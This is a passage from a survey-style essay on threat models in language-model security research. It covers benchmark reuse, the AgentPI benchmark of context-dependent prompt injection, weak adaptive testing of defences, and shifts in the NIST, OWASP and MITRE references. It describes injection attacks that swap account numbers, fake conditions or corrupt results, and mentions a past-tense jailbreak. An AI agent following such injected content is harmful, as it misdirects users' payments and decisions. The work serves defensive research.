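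Zhou and colleagues trace part of this pattern to researchers' separate fields. Cryptographers assume a provider who is curious about the data, and design ways to compute on it without revealing it to the provider. Jailbreak researchers assume an honest provider and a malicious user. Each assumption is reasonable for its own problem, but neither field has much reason to study a provider that substitutes a cheaper model.

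Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of nine companies serving Meta's Llama models in mid-2024, in which 11 of 31 services gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The audit shows that customers could not assume they were getting the advertised model, but it doesn't establish fraud, because compression or a software fault could explain such a difference.

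The query-only user, in contrast, appears in more than half of the 120 studies. Even that is probably an underestimate, because Zhou and colleagues tried to include every study on most subjects but only representative studies of attacks that make a model misbehave, where this user is the most common attacker.

### How an attacker passes from one paper to the next

Benchmark reuse is the best-documented way one paper's attacker shapes another's. Ling and colleagues found AgentDojo in 30 papers and InjecAgent in 11, while no other benchmark appeared in more than five. A team that tests its defence on AgentDojo need not build a simulated bank or mailbox, and it can compare its score with earlier ones. It also adopts AgentDojo's attacker, a content injector whose text is certain to be somewhere the agent looks.

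New benchmarks also draw on old ones. *ARGUS* (2026) introduces AgentLure, which has the same four settings as AgentDojo (banking, travel, workspace and Slack). AgentLure's eight attack types came from a study of existing benchmarks and real attacks.

Cost affects which systems researchers test. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives low cost as one reason for running its experiments on GPT-4o-mini. Zhou and colleagues found that 64.3% of attack and measurement studies included a commercial service, compared with 30.0% of defences. Most defences were tested only on open-weight models under their designers' control. Cost explains only part of this difference, because anyone can send an attack to a commercial model, but a defence that retrains the model needs access to its weights.

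Some attackers are also easier to study than others because their success is easier to score and compare. Ling and colleagues found attack success rates in 129 papers, but a measure of usefulness in only 22, delay in eight and cost in seven. A program can easily check whether an agent made a forbidden payment, but it is harder to score an attacker who slowly biases an agent's advice. A researcher who wants a clear score therefore has a reason to study the payment attack.

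Baek and colleagues point out that "success" in the common score can mean that a model printed a forbidden phrase, chose a malicious tool or changed something outside the system. They recommend reporting separately whether the attack influenced the model, redirected the agent and caused a verified effect.

The influence of reviewers is harder to establish. Since at least 2019, prominent researchers have said that defences must face adaptive attacks, yet Zhou and colleagues found full adaptive tests for only 5 of the 20 defences meant to keep models behaving as intended. Another seven had partial tests and eight had none. The two coders agreed less often about this than about anything else they labelled, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, it seems that many reviewers did not insist on adaptive tests, since so few defences had full ones. Measuring reviewers' influence directly would require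 comparing reviews of accepted and rejected papers, which none of these surveys did.

### AgentPI and the tasks that benchmarks left out

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to follow the setup steps in a project's README file. The steps appear only in the file, not in the request. A defence that permits only actions named in the user's request will block an attacker's instruction in the file, but also all the legitimate steps. On a benchmark where every request spells out its own steps, this defence would appear to stop attacks without making the agent less useful.

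Wang and colleagues found that 34 of 41 prompt injection defences could not handle context-dependent tasks, in which the agent's next action depends on what it reads, without a person's help. They had searched Google Scholar for work on prompt injection up to 20 October 2025, left out papers on jailbreaks, and kept 37 on attacks and 41 on defences. They also reported that none of the five benchmarks they reviewed, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, contained context-dependent tasks.

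In February 2026 they introduced AgentPI, a benchmark with five types of context-dependent task and an attack for each. They tested eight defences. The last column describes the results for two of the stronger ones: MELON, which repeats the run without the user's request, and Progent, which applies permission rules to tool calls.

| What the user wants | What the attacker does | Result with MELON or Progent |
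|---|---|---|
| call a particular tool next | gets the agent to call a different one | almost no attacks succeed |
| copy a detail, such as an account number, into a tool call | substitutes another detail | little better than no defence |
| do one thing or another, depending on a condition | fakes the condition | little better than no defence |
| compare or calculate before acting | corrupts the result | little better than no defence |
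| follow the instructions in a document | adds a harmful instruction | almost no attacks succeed |

The two defences work well against attacks that require a forbidden action but poorly against attacks that misuse a permitted one, because a rule that allows a payment does not check how the agent chose the account number.

Progent's security also made the agent much less useful. The agent completed fewer than 30% of ordinary tasks, and it finished in about 79% of the usual time largely because the defence ended many tasks early. A benchmark that reported only attacks and speed would have made Progent look excellent. An agent using Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal, took about three times as long as an undefended one. Delimiters and paraphrasing preserved usefulness but gave little protection.

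These results do not measure the risk to current products, because GPT-4o-mini was already an old, small model in 2026. Some of the attacks are also ordinary deception that would fool a careful human assistant, as when the user says to cancel a trip in bad weather and the attacker controls the weather report. The remedy is a more reliable source, and it would be unfair to blame a defence that checks permissions.

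The claim about the five benchmarks is slightly overstated. *AutoDojo* showed that some of AgentDojo's banking tasks leave much for the agent to decide, so context-dependent tasks were rare in the benchmarks but not absent.

It is also unclear how much the benchmarks caused the weakness in the defences. Designers may have made defences ignore instructions in outside text because that is the simplest way to stop an injection, whatever the test. Seven of the 41 defences could already handle context-dependent tasks, even though this added little to their score on any benchmark. AgentPI does show that a defence could have the weakness and still score well on the benchmarks.

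AgentLure followed in May 2026 with 40 context-dependent tasks, whose requests deliberately omit details the agent has to look up. It fills the same gap as AgentPI, but the dates alone do not show that one led to the other. In November, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) still objected that defences and benchmarks treat prompt injection as a single threat, so developers cannot match a defence to their own threat model. It proposes describing each attack along nine dimensions, which cover the user's task and the surrounding system as well as the injected text.

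### Measurable problems or realistic systems

Adding realistic tasks makes a benchmark more relevant but can make its results harder to interpret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn et al., 2025) argued that research on language models was repeating the mistakes of image research, where teams pursued better scores with unreliable tests. Language models are even harder to test, because another model often has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and both the judge and the commercial model under attack may change without notice.

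Schwinn and colleagues want more researchers to work on narrow problems with a definite answer. One example is getting a model to write slurs, which a simple program can detect. Another is getting a model to reveal a key that researchers have trained it to withhold unless it receives a certain hidden input. The researchers know that a successful attack exists, so if an automated attack finds nothing, the search has failed.

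That second example restores a check that image researchers could take for granted. An attacker who may change every pixel can always replace a cat with a dog, so a defence that survives unlimited changes must have been tested badly. With language models, even an unrestricted automated attack may fail because it searches poorly. Unless researchers already know of an input that defeats the defence, they cannot tell whether a failed attack means the defence is strong or the search was poor.

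They also recommend open models, shared leaderboards and research access to fixed versions of commercial models. They say reviewers should discourage attacks without public code. Evertz and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked a secret at very different rates, which supports the request for fixed versions.

Schwinn and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to work on whole systems, and they give the arguments against it. A real attacker has to get past filters and monitoring that a narrow test omits. People found that they could jailbreak most leading models by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. New products also create threats that nobody has defined yet, and rapid progress can make results on small models obsolete. Gilmer and colleagues' account of small image perturbations gives another reason for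 caution, since solutions to that toy problem mostly did not carry over to other problems.

The two sides disagree even about how to score an attack. Four of the five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed rely mainly on fixed checks, such as looking for a certain string or tool call. Wang and colleagues call these checks too coarse because an attack can partly succeed and still fail them. They would rather judge the agent's whole sequence of actions. By Schwinn and colleagues' reasoning, a fixed check is valuable because everyone who runs it gets the same answer.

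The right test depends on the claim. A model with a hidden key is useful for showing that one search method beats another, but it cannot show that an email assistant is safe. That requires a test with the assistant's filters and permissions, and with requests like those its users make. AgentPI suggests that the two aims are partly compatible, because it made one neglected feature of real tasks measurable.

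### What changed in the standards

Many companies learn which attackers to consider from three public references. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, ranks the main risks to applications built on language models. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques that it regularly expands.

| Reference | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
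| NIST taxonomy | January 2024: hostile users carry out "direct prompt injection" | March 2025: the category becomes "direct prompting attacks", and agents get their own section |
| OWASP list | 2023: separate entries for denial of service, model theft and insecure plugins | 2025: "unbounded consumption" covers runaway costs and copying a model through its API; new entries for leaked system prompts and weaknesses in retrieval stores |
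| MITRE ATLAS | 2021: mostly attacks on classifiers and similar models | 2023: prompt injection and jailbreaks added; 2025: attacks through an agent's memory and tools added |

NIST's new name makes it easier to distinguish a hostile user from a content injector. OWASP's revised entries reflect products that search documents and charge by the token. In December 2025 OWASP also published a separate list for agents, with entries for poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and rogue agents. Memory and coordination are therefore prominent in a standard, although they appear in few of the papers that Ling and colleagues counted.

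These changes followed research on the same attacks, but the timing does not show that the research caused them. OWASP says it added leaked system prompts in response to real incidents and requests from its community, so practice had at least some documented influence on that change.

Standards have also influenced research, at least in how reviewers classify attacks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, checked their categories against all three references. Baek and colleagues used OWASP and ATLAS for terms and attack patterns that academic papers might have missed. Reviewers still list different attackers, however. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include an insider with access to logs and settings. Zhou and colleagues do not, but they include a customer who spies on others through shared hardware.

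There is less evidence that standards determine which defences people build. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations with the research they had collected. OWASP and ATLAS both list attacks that run up a victim's costs, yet none of the 50 defences addresses them. The standards also leave out the dishonest provider, as none of the seven groups requires that customers be able to check which model handled a request or how many tokens they should pay for.
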